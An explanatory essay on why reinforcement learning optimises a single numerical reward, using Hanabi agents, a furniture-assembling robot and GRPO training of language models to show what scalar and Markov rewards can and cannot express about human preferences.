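# Why reinforcement learning optimises a numerical reward, and what objective benchmarks leave out of systems that work with people

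## How does learning from reward differ from following written rules?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. People don't supply the right answer for each case, as they do in supervised learning, or write down in advance what the program should do. Engineers have used the method to build programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, to choose which advertisement a web page shows, and to train the language models behind chat assistants.

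In the older alternative to learning from reward, a programmer writes out the behaviour as a list of conditions, each with an action attached. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre that studies how people work alongside such programs, gives the usual reason for preferring reward. A task like driving a car has far too many possible outcomes for anyone to code them all as "if/then" statements. That is a fair reason, but the choice has other consequences, several of which matter only when a person has to work with the finished program.

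### The loop

In the standard description, an agent (the program that chooses) interacts with an environment (whatever it acts on). At each step the agent faces a situation, called a state. Its policy maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The environment changes in response, the agent receives a reward, and a training procedure uses that reward to adjust the policy.

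A reward covers one step, and a policy that maximised each step's reward separately would ignore how its actions affect later rewards. Training therefore aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the task, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so a policy that reaches the reward sooner scores slightly higher. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If a task has a known last step, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

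A learned agent is a program whose policy came out of this loop, while a rule-based agent chooses by following conditions and actions that a person wrote.

### Hanabi

Agents that learn from reward and agents that follow written rules can both play the card game Hanabi, and people can play with them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test problem for AI research. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) still describes it as a standard testbed for cooperation that relies on conventions, which are shared ways of reading more into an action than its literal content.

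The players share one score as a team. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outward, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25.

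On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. This uses one of eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A played card must be the next one in its colour's stack; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the team loses its third life, when all five stacks are complete, or when the deck runs out and each player has had one more turn.

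The rules limit how many hints a team can give. Bard and colleagues calculate a maximum of 29 per game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play. Players therefore act on partial information and infer more from why their partner chose a particular hint. Suppose my partner points to my one red card and says nothing about its rank. I can reason that the hint would be wasted unless the card can be played. According to Bard and colleagues, complete beginners both give such hints and act on them in their first game.

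### One hint, decided twice

Suppose the red stack shows a 1 and the other four stacks are empty. The partner holds a red 2, a green 2 and three high cards in other colours, and has had no hints. The red 2 can be played, but the green 2 can't because the green stack has no 1.

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, define a rule-based agent as one that runs down a list of rules in order of priority and takes the action from the first rule that applies. For our position the relevant line might read:

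*If a hint token is left, and the partner holds a card that fits a stack, and no earlier hint has identified it, then name its colour or its rank, whichever points to fewer other cards.*

The rule yields "red", because "2" would also point to the green card. If no tokens were left, or the partner held no fitting card, the rule would yield nothing and the agent would move to the next line. Canaan and colleagues found that the lists people write follow roughly the same order: play a good card, hint at a partner's good card, discard a useless card, point out a partner's useless card.

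SmartBot, a program by Arthur O'Dwyer, is an agent of this family that keeps better track of what all players can publicly infer about every card. It can therefore play a card that its partner does not realise it has identified, so the partner does not need to give a hint about it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues chose SmartBot for their experiment with human players because no rule-based agent had scored higher in games with copies of itself.

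A learned agent reaches the same decision differently. In the software that Bard and colleagues released, the agent receives the position as a string of bits and returns an integer that stands for an action. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: play or discard any of five cards, or name any of five colours or five ranks. A neural network turns the bits into a probability for each action. The network contains no written rule about cards that fit. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.9 in our position, that is because similar hints in similar positions tended to precede higher scores in earlier games.

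Siu and colleagues note that learned agents in Hanabi use the game's score as their reward. Hints show why these agents also need the return. A hint uses up a token and earns no points itself, but it can lead to a point a turn later if the partner plays the right card. An agent with γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, would have nothing to gain from hinting.

### One learning step with numbers

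We can reduce the game to this single decision, where an untrained policy gives the hints "red" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each. The policy stores a number for each hint, called its preference. A formula called softmax converts these preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their total. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) starts all preferences at zero, which makes all actions equally likely.

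By chance the agent picks "red". The partner plays the red 2, the team gains a point, and the reward is 1. The update rule in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) then changes both preferences:

- chosen hint: new preference = old preference + η × (1 − π) × (R − B)
- other hint: new preference = old preference − η × π × (R − B)

Here π is the current probability of the hint in question, R is the reward, η is the step size and B is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. With η = 1 and B = 0:

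- "red": 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) = +0.5
- "2": 0 − 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = −0.5

The new probability of "red" is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607), or about 0.73. A second success with the same hint would lift it to about 0.82. The steps get smaller because the factor 1 − π shrinks as the hint becomes more likely.

With a baseline of B = 0, a hint that earns nothing leaves the policy unchanged. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) instead sets the baseline to an estimate of the average reward, so a below-average reward makes the action that produced it less likely. If that average were 0.5, a failed "red" from the starting position would lower the probability of choosing "red" to about 0.38.

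This calculation uses only the hint the agent chose, the probability of each hint, and the reward the agent received. It doesn't include why the hint led to that reward. The partner may have reasoned that a lone red card must be playable, or may have picked a card at random and been lucky, and in both cases "red" moves to 0.73. If the agent had happened to try "2" first, and the partner had guessed correctly between the two cards, "2" would have moved to 0.73 instead.

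Luck of this kind averages out only over many games. The score of a full game also reflects dozens of decisions, so a good hint gets little credit if the team later plays badly. Bard and colleagues trained one agent, ACHA, for 20 billion steps. They estimated that the computation would take about 100 years on a single processor, though they say this is probably an overestimate. ACHA uses a more complex version of the update above, with a learned baseline.

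### Where the knowledge comes from

With written rules, the knowledge of the game comes from the people who write them. The best-known contrast with learning from reward is in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through huge numbers of continuations and scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function. Its engineers built that function largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters, using features such as king safety and pawn structure. The function wasn't a list of if/then rules like the Hanabi agents', but its chess knowledge still came from people. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented twenty years later, also searched ahead, but it learned to evaluate positions through training. It started with the rules of chess and random moves, played against itself, and adjusted a neural network based on whether it won, drew or lost,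 without anyone giving it values for pieces such as the rook.

The line between written rules and learning from reward is less clear in practice. Canaan and colleagues took a library of hand-written rules and used a genetic algorithm to search, over 500 generations, for the order that scored best. Many of the rules were close to ones described in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017). The learned agents also had help from Bard and colleagues' software, which works out what each past hint rules out so that the agents need not learn to remember it.

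Learned agents do not always outscore hand-written ones in Hanabi. In the two-player results of Bard and colleagues, the hand-written SmartBot averaged 22.99 points and the learned agent ACHA averaged 22.73. With three or more players, the hand-written agents outscored both ACHA and the other general-purpose learner in the comparison. A third learned agent, BAD, designed for the kind of joint learning problem that Hanabi poses, outscored SmartBot with two players, scoring 23.92, but has no reported results for larger teams. The later survey of published two-player results by Siu and colleagues gives 24.6 for the best learned agent and 23.0 for SmartBot, though they warn that test conditions differed between studies.

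### Surprises and repairs

Any agent eventually meets a situation that its makers did not plan for. In a rule list, the last rules apply when none of the earlier ones do. One list that Canaan and colleagues evolved for play with mixed partners, before they added their own rules to the library, ends in a random hint, which is crude but easy to see in the list. SmartBot has a subtler weakness. Its inferences assume that its partner also follows SmartBot's policy. Bard and colleagues describe how, with a different partner, SmartBot can conclude that no possible value remains for one of its own cards, a contradiction that a programmer can test for.

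A learned policy has no final default rule for unfamiliar situations. It returns action probabilities for any input, and they look the same whether training covered the situation thousands of times or never. Bard and colleagues took learned agents that did well with copies of themselves and paired them with agents from separate training runs, and these teams scored slightly above zero. So neither approach is safe with an unfamiliar partner, but a rule-based agent's failure is easier to trace.

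Tracing a fault to a written rule is also the first step in repairing it. The first two lines of that same evolved list both apply while the agent has more than one life left. The first is to play a card that is at least 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the second is to play one that is at least 60 per cent likely to be safe. Canaan and colleagues , reading the list, noticed the redundancy, since any card that passes the first test also passes the second. Deleting one line removes the redundancy, and anyone can see in advance what the deletion will do.

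A trained network has no single written rule to correct, because a bad habit is spread over many thousands of numerical weights. Siu and colleagues mention two possible remedies for a learned Hanabi agent. One is a logic filter that blocks obvious mistakes, which amounts to adding a few written rules on top of the policy. The other is to change the reward so that moves that break a partner's trust are penalised more heavily, then train again. Retraining can also change other behaviour, so designers have to test the new policy to find out what the change did.

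### Predicting the next move

A person with the rule list can often work out what the agent will do next, but only if they can follow the rules during play. HatBot, another rule-based Hanabi program, computes a recommended action for every other player, adds the recommendations using modular arithmetic, and encodes the total in its choice of hint. People designed every step, but Bard and colleagues still judge the scheme unintuitive for human players, although people could learn it.

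People have to watch a learned agent and form a theory of its behaviour, because there is no list of rules to consult. That theory can be wrong even when the agent plays excellently. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, move 37 of the second game was so unusual that human commentators took it for a mistake. Later analysis showed that the move was very well calculated.

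AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so it didn't matter that commentators mistook move 37 for a blunder. A Go move can work even if the opponent doesn't understand it. In Hanabi, the same mistake would hurt the team, because the partner has to act on a hint within a turn or two. A partner who mistakes a clever hint for a blunder will ignore it or play the wrong card. A move in Hanabi is therefore bad if nobody at the table understands it, because its quality depends on how the partner interprets it.

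### People still write the score

Learning from reward still requires human judgement, but people use it to decide what earns the reward instead of specifying which actions the system should take.

In Hanabi, that decision can change how much risk a player should take. The published rules give a team zero points if it loses its third life, but Bard and colleagues point out that much of the early research still counted the cards on the stacks. Fukushima and colleagues call the two versions strict and partial scoring. On the last turn of a game, a team might have 20 points and one life left. The player can discard and finish on 20, or try a card that has a 60 per cent chance of fitting. Under partial scoring, trying the card is worth 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 20 = 20.6 points on average, so a policy that maximises the score will do it. Under strict scoring it is worth only 0.6 × 21 = 12.6, and the player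 should discard unless the card is more than 95 per cent likely to fit.

Which agent is better also depends on what is measured. In two-player games tested by Bard and colleagues, FireFlower, a rule-based program designed to win outright, reached the full 25 points 52.6 per cent of the time. SmartBot did so in 29.6 per cent of its games but had the higher average score, 22.99 points to FireFlower's 22.56.

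Both of these counts are objective metrics, meaning that a fixed procedure computes them from the task without using anyone's opinion of the game. Other examples include points, error rates, completion times, and the number of software tests passed or answers matched. A subjective measure is a person's own report on the system. Siu and colleagues had people play with SmartBot and with a learned agent, and asked them to rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale. These ratings are also numbers, but a program can't compute them from the cards.

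A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which lets researchers compare systems built by different groups. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over at least 1,000 games for each number of players. A program can play that many games in an afternoon, while each participant in Siu and colleagues' human study needed around two hours to play six games and a warm-up.

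A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the system should show advertisements that are relevant to the page, but relevance is hard to measure, so the reward is the number of clicks. People click on relevant advertisements, but they also click by accident or because a picture is startling, and every click earns the same reward. The Hanabi score is the goal itself within the game, because the rules define success that way, but it is a proxy when the question is whether the agent makes a good partner for a person.

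## Why is the reward a single number, and what can it not express?

A Hanabi agent could receive two rewards, one for points and one for how its partner feels about the game, but the learning step cannot use two separate rewards. Suppose the agent gives the hint "red", and the partner plays the right card but finds the hint baffling, which gives +1 for points and −1 for comfort. In the update worked through earlier, the points reward on its own would raise the stored preference for "red", and the comfort reward on its own would lower it by the same amount. Somebody has to decide how much each reward counts before training can raise or lower the preference. Choosing an action raises the same problem, because no action is best until the actions are ranked in a single order.

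A single number that arrives step by step also saves computation. The value of a position is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the position after it, so a program can reuse values it has already calculated, a method called dynamic programming. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that researchers settled on discounted, step-by-step reward partly because it makes this calculation easy. They also treat reward as a notation for a ranking of policies, or ways to behave, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If we gave a Hanabi agent a reward of 10 per card instead of 1, the totals would change but the ranking of policies would not.

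### Two claims about reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal or purpose can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives along the way. "Expected" means averaged over chance outcomes.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) went further, proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. One of its examples is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company.

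Critics attacked this second claim. Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it almost meaninglessly vague and said its proponents repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. Glukhov, in *Reward is not enough* (2022), denied that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language or social intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), accepted that reward maximisation could account for some abilities, such as imitation, but noted that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment about a machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

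The pebble argument concerns which abilities would emerge if an agent pursued a reward. Anyone who wants a good teammate must first ask whether "be a good partner to this person" can be written as a reward at all. This question falls under Sutton's original hypothesis, and mathematics gives a fairly exact answer to it.

### Four conditions for a number to exist

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) look for the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They define a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The ranking must also cover lotteries, such as a 70 per cent chance of one history and a 30 per cent chance of another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers, called utilities, can represent such a ranking if and only if it meets four conditions, or axioms.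 The utility of a lottery is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Imagine that Dana assembles furniture with a robot in one-hour sessions, and that we want a reward that matches her ranking of those sessions.

Under the first axiom, completeness, Dana can compare any two sessions. Suppose the robot finished a wardrobe in one session but ordered her about, while in the other it kept to her pace and they got half as far. She may prefer either session or find them equally good, but she must have a view. To tell whether she finds them equally good or has no view, we can make one session five minutes faster. If they were equally good, she should now prefer the improved one. If she still can't choose, they weren't equal and completeness fails. Many people would be in that position if asked to trade speed against courtesy.

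Transitivity means that if Dana prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. People do break this rule. In a row of robots, each slightly faster and slightly ruder than the one before, Dana might choose the faster robot from every neighbouring pair because the difference in manners is barely noticeable, yet prefer the slowest robot to the fastest. Few people would defend such a cycle once they saw it. Bowling and colleagues argue more generally that although people's choices often deviate from the axioms, this doesn't show that their goals can't be stated consistently.

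The third axiom, independence, concerns chance. If Dana prefers X to Y, she should also prefer a coin toss between X and some third outcome to a coin toss between Y and that same outcome. Suppose one way of working is certain to yield three shelves, and another has an 80 per cent chance of yielding four and otherwise yields none. Dana chooses the certain three. Then she learns that there is a 75 per cent chance that the wood won't arrive, in which case nothing gets built either way. Her options are now a 25 per cent chance of three shelves or a 20 per cent chance of four, and she switches to the four. The switch violates independence, because the missing wood affects both options equally. The economist Maurice Allais made such reversals famous with choices between sums of money. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite his paradox in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* when they warn that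 the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals.

Continuity, the last of the four, requires that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Suppose Dana ranks a finished wardrobe above a half-finished one, and both above an injured hand. There must then be some probability of injury at which gambling between the finished wardrobe and the injury is exactly as good to her as the certain half-finished wardrobe. If she says that no risk of injury, however small, is worth taking to get the wardrobe finished, she has rejected continuity.

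Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what follows from her answer. They replace the continuity axiom with one called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. A single number cannot represent that ranking, so the agent needs two. It compares options by the first, which measures safety, and uses the second, which covers everything else, only to break ties. Optimal policies under this two-number reward keep many of the convenient properties they have under ordinary reward.

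The ranked pair matches what Dana said, but perhaps not what she wants. A robot that followed it would abandon the wardrobe to cut the chance of injury from two in a billion to one in a billion. Dana presumably drives to the shop for screws, so she accepts small risks for small gains. Her refusal may mean only that she weights injury very heavily, and a single number can express that.

### The fifth condition

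The four axioms give a utility for a complete history. To turn it into a reward, we could define each step's reward as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that this works in principle but requires perfect memory, since the same action could earn a different reward after each different history. Standard learning methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

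For a Markov reward to exist, the ranking has to meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two ways the session might continue, A and B. Write t·A for "t, then A". The condition is that t·A is better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B, where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. In terms of utility:

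u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Moving the terms around gives:

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

The left side mentions only A and the right side only B, and the equation holds for any pair of continuations. Both sides must therefore equal a quantity that depends on t alone. If we call that quantity r(t), the utility of any history that starts with t is:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return from the first section, except that the discount may depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking can be written this way exactly when it meets all five conditions.

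An early step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations, or remove it if γ(t) is 0, but it can never reverse it. This is a strong assumption about the preferences of someone who works with a partner. Suppose the robot snaps "hurry up" at Dana in the first minute, and can then either apologise or carry on working. After the remark, she prefers the apology. Without the remark, she would find an apology a puzzling waste of time and would prefer the robot to carry on working. The remark reverses her ranking of the two continuations, so no reward that depends only on the current step can match her preferences.

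*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) addresses the same difficulty in rewards fitted to human judgements. Existing methods assumed that people assess each step of an agent's behaviour separately. The paper drops this assumption and gives the reward model a hidden state that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far.

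### A task that needs memory

Two years before the theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one simple example, an agent on a grid can move left, right, up or down, but must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If the agent knows only which square it is on, no reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

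A smaller case shows why. A robot meets Dana in one corridor and then in another. It may keep left or right as long as it does the same in both, because then she knows what to expect. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The totals are:

- left in both: L₁ + L₂
- right in both: R₁ + R₂
- left, then right: L₁ + R₂
- right, then left: R₁ + L₂

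The totals for the two consistent policies add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the totals for the two inconsistent ones. So no choice of rewards can make both consistent policies score higher than both inconsistent ones, because the consistent pair would then have the larger sum. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

The problem disappears if the robot's state also records which side it kept to in the first corridor, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side in the second and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, because keeping left in the second corridor can be better or worse depending on what the robot did in the first, as with the apology. They credit the general solution of adding the missing information to the state to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*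 (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022).

Such tasks are not rare. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked which sets a Markov reward could express. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The algorithm they used quickly finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. If none exists, the state may be leaving out something the task depends on.

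The designer still has to know what the robot should remember. Storing everything is rarely practical, since an agent with 20 actions, as in two-player Hanabi, can produce 3.2 million sequences of its own actions in five turns. Remembering the last corridor takes little memory, but a designer would include it only after thinking about how people pass each other.

### Two goals and three ways to spend an hour

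Suppose the robot can run a session in three ways, each with a task score and a comfort rating from Dana, both out of 10. Option A gives (10, 0), meaning the wardrobe is perfect but Dana is miserable. Option B gives (4, 4), and option C gives (0, 10).

A weighted sum is the obvious way to combine two values into one number, and designers use one whenever they subtract a penalty from a task score. If the task score has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, then A is worth 10w, C is worth 10(1 − w), and B is worth 4 for any w. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so A or C is always worth at least 5. No weighted sum therefore selects B, even though it is the only option in which neither value is zero.

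A single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as Silver and colleagues wrote, but some reasonable compromises are not the best choice under any weighting. Vamplew and colleagues raised this problem in response to Silver and colleagues.

Whether B is a reasonable compromise depends on how we combine the values from Dana's sessions. She might care about the worse of the two values, because she thinks a good wardrobe doesn't make up for a miserable hour, or a pleasant hour for a bad wardrobe. Even then, there are two ways to combine the sessions, and they give different results for a robot that tosses a fair coin before each session to choose between A and C.

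| What the robot does | Average task score | Average comfort | Worse value in each session, averaged | Worse of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B every time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C every time | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If what matters is the worse of the two values in each session, B is better than the coin flip, scoring 4 against 0, because every session the coin produces has a zero in it. A single number can express this goal by giving the robot the smaller of the two values as its reward at the end of each session. If points and comfort build up during the hour, the robot's state must include the running totals. Abel and Ho mention similar work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), who add a running total to the state so that an agent can pursue goals such as keeping its return within a range.

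If only the long-run averages matter, the coin flip wins with 5 against B's 4. Judged by the worse average, B also beats A by 4 to 0. Mixing B half and half with C gives averages of (2, 7), while mixing A with C in the same way gives (5, 5), so the mixture with A now wins by 5 to 2. Dana preferred B to A, but adding the same chance of C to both reverses her preference, which violates independence.

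No reward for single sessions can reproduce that choice. If A earns a and C earns c, the coin flip earns (a + c)/2 on average, which is never more than the larger of a and c. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore never needs to toss a coin. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make the same point about goals with limits, such as gathering food while keeping average risk below a set level. The best policy for such a goal may have to be random, for instance foraging half of the time, whereas an ordinary reward always has a best policy without randomness. Bowling and colleagues also show that goals with limits on averages can violate independence.

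We can avoid this problem by treating a hundred sessions as one history. The robot then receives one reward at the end, equal to the worse of the two averages over the whole run, and it can earn 5 by alternating A and C. Independence holds again because Dana is now ranking whole runs instead of single sessions. But the robot must wait a hundred hours for any feedback.

A manager who sees only the quarterly figures might be happy with alternation. Dana, who spends every other session miserable, probably isn't.

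### Keeping the numbers apart

Vamplew and colleagues conclude that an agent should receive a vector, a list of separate rewards, and that the trade-off between them should come later, partly so that the agent can adapt when priorities change. Suppose the robot has learned that A, B and C give task and comfort rewards of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With weights of 0.7 for the task and 0.3 for comfort, it picks A, which is worth 7. If Dana has a bad week and the weights swap, C is worth 7 and the robot can switch to it at once. A robot that had received only the combined number would have learned that A was worth 7, B 4 and C 3, and would have to learn the new values from scratch.

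Vamplew and colleagues also consider who should choose the trade-offs. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and harm to several kinds of bystander, but its engineers are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers and may not bear responsibility for the result. Keeping the rewards separate would let other people see the available trade-offs, choose among them and revise the choice after an incident. After a bad decision, the system could also report which goals it had sacrificed for which others, instead of reporting only that the action had the highest score.

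One reply is that the robot does only one thing in the end, and by choosing B it ranks B above A and C on that occasion. If all its choices satisfy the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that maximising the expected value of some single number would produce the same choices. Bowling and colleagues accept that vectors can express more goals than single numbers, but each of the extra goals violates at least one axiom.

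The reply is correct, and it shows that having several goals isn't enough to rule out a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that hunger and pain can't share one signal because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for days. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise the reward hypothesis, concede that a reward can handle this if the animal's condition is part of the state, so that food earns more when the animal is hungry. But the reply doesn't answer the practical case for vectors, because the final choice that implies a ranking can still be made by the person affected, after she has seen the alternatives.

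It also assumes that there is a ranking to find. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt this in *Three Dogmas*, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They likewise ask what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, or both happiness and justice. Anyone who writes a reward function has to assume such a scale, because completeness requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable. If Dana has no ranking of the bossy session and the slow one, a designer can still assign them 6 and 5, and the robot will run. The ranking is then the designer's, and no one could tell from the robot's behaviour that Dana had none.

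Hamidi and Deacon apply incomparability to evolution. They argue that no reward could represent what evolution does, because it produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. That may be right about evolution, but it has little bearing on a robot that must act within the next minute.

By 2026 Abel and Ho were treating how to state a goal as a design choice, comparing a dozen or so ways by what each can express and how easily a program can compute with it. Several, including goals with constraints and goals sensitive to risk, express more than a Markov reward and still allow dynamic programming. If Abel and Ho are right, computational convenience is a weaker reason for using a single discounted sum than its long dominance suggests.

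### Inexpressible or merely unwritten

People who complain that "you can't put a number on that" may mean that no number exists or that nobody knows what it is. The theorem supports only the first complaint. No number can represent a refusal to accept any risk of injury, a preference for the best averages over chance, or Dana's inability to compare two sessions. Other goals do have a number, but nobody knows it.

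Michael Littman and colleagues, whom Abel, Dabney and colleagues quote, described the second kind when they noted the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". A scuffed wall violates no axiom. If we asked Dana how many minutes of delay she would accept to avoid one, she might say five, which would fix the exchange rate. But she might say twenty if the flat was rented and none if she was about to repaint. A designer would need an answer for each of these cases, and for dropped screws, blocked doorways and badly timed questions. Nobody will think of most of these cases until they happen.

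Theory offers limited help with this. The algorithm of Abel, Dabney and colleagues finds a reward when one exists, but somebody must first specify which policies are acceptable. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know whose home the robot will enter may be unable to write one reward that works in every home. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar complaint about *Reward is enough*, noting that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward called survival teaches us nothing about how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

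Much of what Dana wants from the robot is unwritten in this sense. She wants it to apologise when it has been rude, keep to the same side of the corridor and not sacrifice her comfort for a better wardrobe. A reward can assign a number to each of these if the state includes the right memory. Finding that number takes detailed knowledge of Dana, which can't be obtained from the furniture.

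## Why is a clean score easier to optimise than what people prefer?

Ross Allen, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, says so few systems aim at what people like because "it's easier to work on AI that improves a very clean number" than on AI for the "mushier world of human preferences". He was talking about agents that play the card game Hanabi, but the remark applies just as well to language models.

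A score can be clean in several ways. It may take almost no compute, be ready in milliseconds, come out the same on a second run and still be right next year. Two judges may agree on it, or it may not need a judge. Even if a reward for Dana's robot exists, it has few of these advantages, because the designer has to get it from Dana one judgement at a time.

### Learning from a program's verdict

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the result. The program might run a unit test, which checks one behaviour of a piece of software, or compare an answer with the known one. A common way to train language models on such rewards is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the loop in roughly these steps:

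1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the others less likely. A cap limits how far one round can move any probability.
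5. The updated model writes the next round of answers.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are:

- each correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The group average is the baseline B in the Hanabi update from the first section. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and Verma notes that this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead calculates the baseline from answers it already generates for training. Comparing each answer with the group average also accounts for the question's difficulty, since all eight answers are attempts at the same question.

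Scoring answers 1 and 0 rather than 1 and −1 makes no difference here. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1. In our example, the average would then be −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation does affect the size of the advantages, though. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but if four are correct, each correct answer gets 1. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias because questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong produce larger advantages.

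### When all the answers agree

If all eight answers are correct, the average reward is 1, and if all eight are wrong, it is 0. Either way, every reward minus the average is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. When a model gets a question right 25 per cent of the time, about 10 per cent of its groups will have identical rewards like this. Once it gets the question right 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of them will.

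DAPO discards groups in which every answer succeeds or every answer fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. When its developers added this step to their other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model with success rate p must generate an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers to get at least one success and one failure. The average is about 4 answers at a success rate of 25 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent.

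These groups give no learning signal because the baseline is the group's own average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that a method that compares each answer with a fixed reference can still learn from a group whose answers all get the same score.

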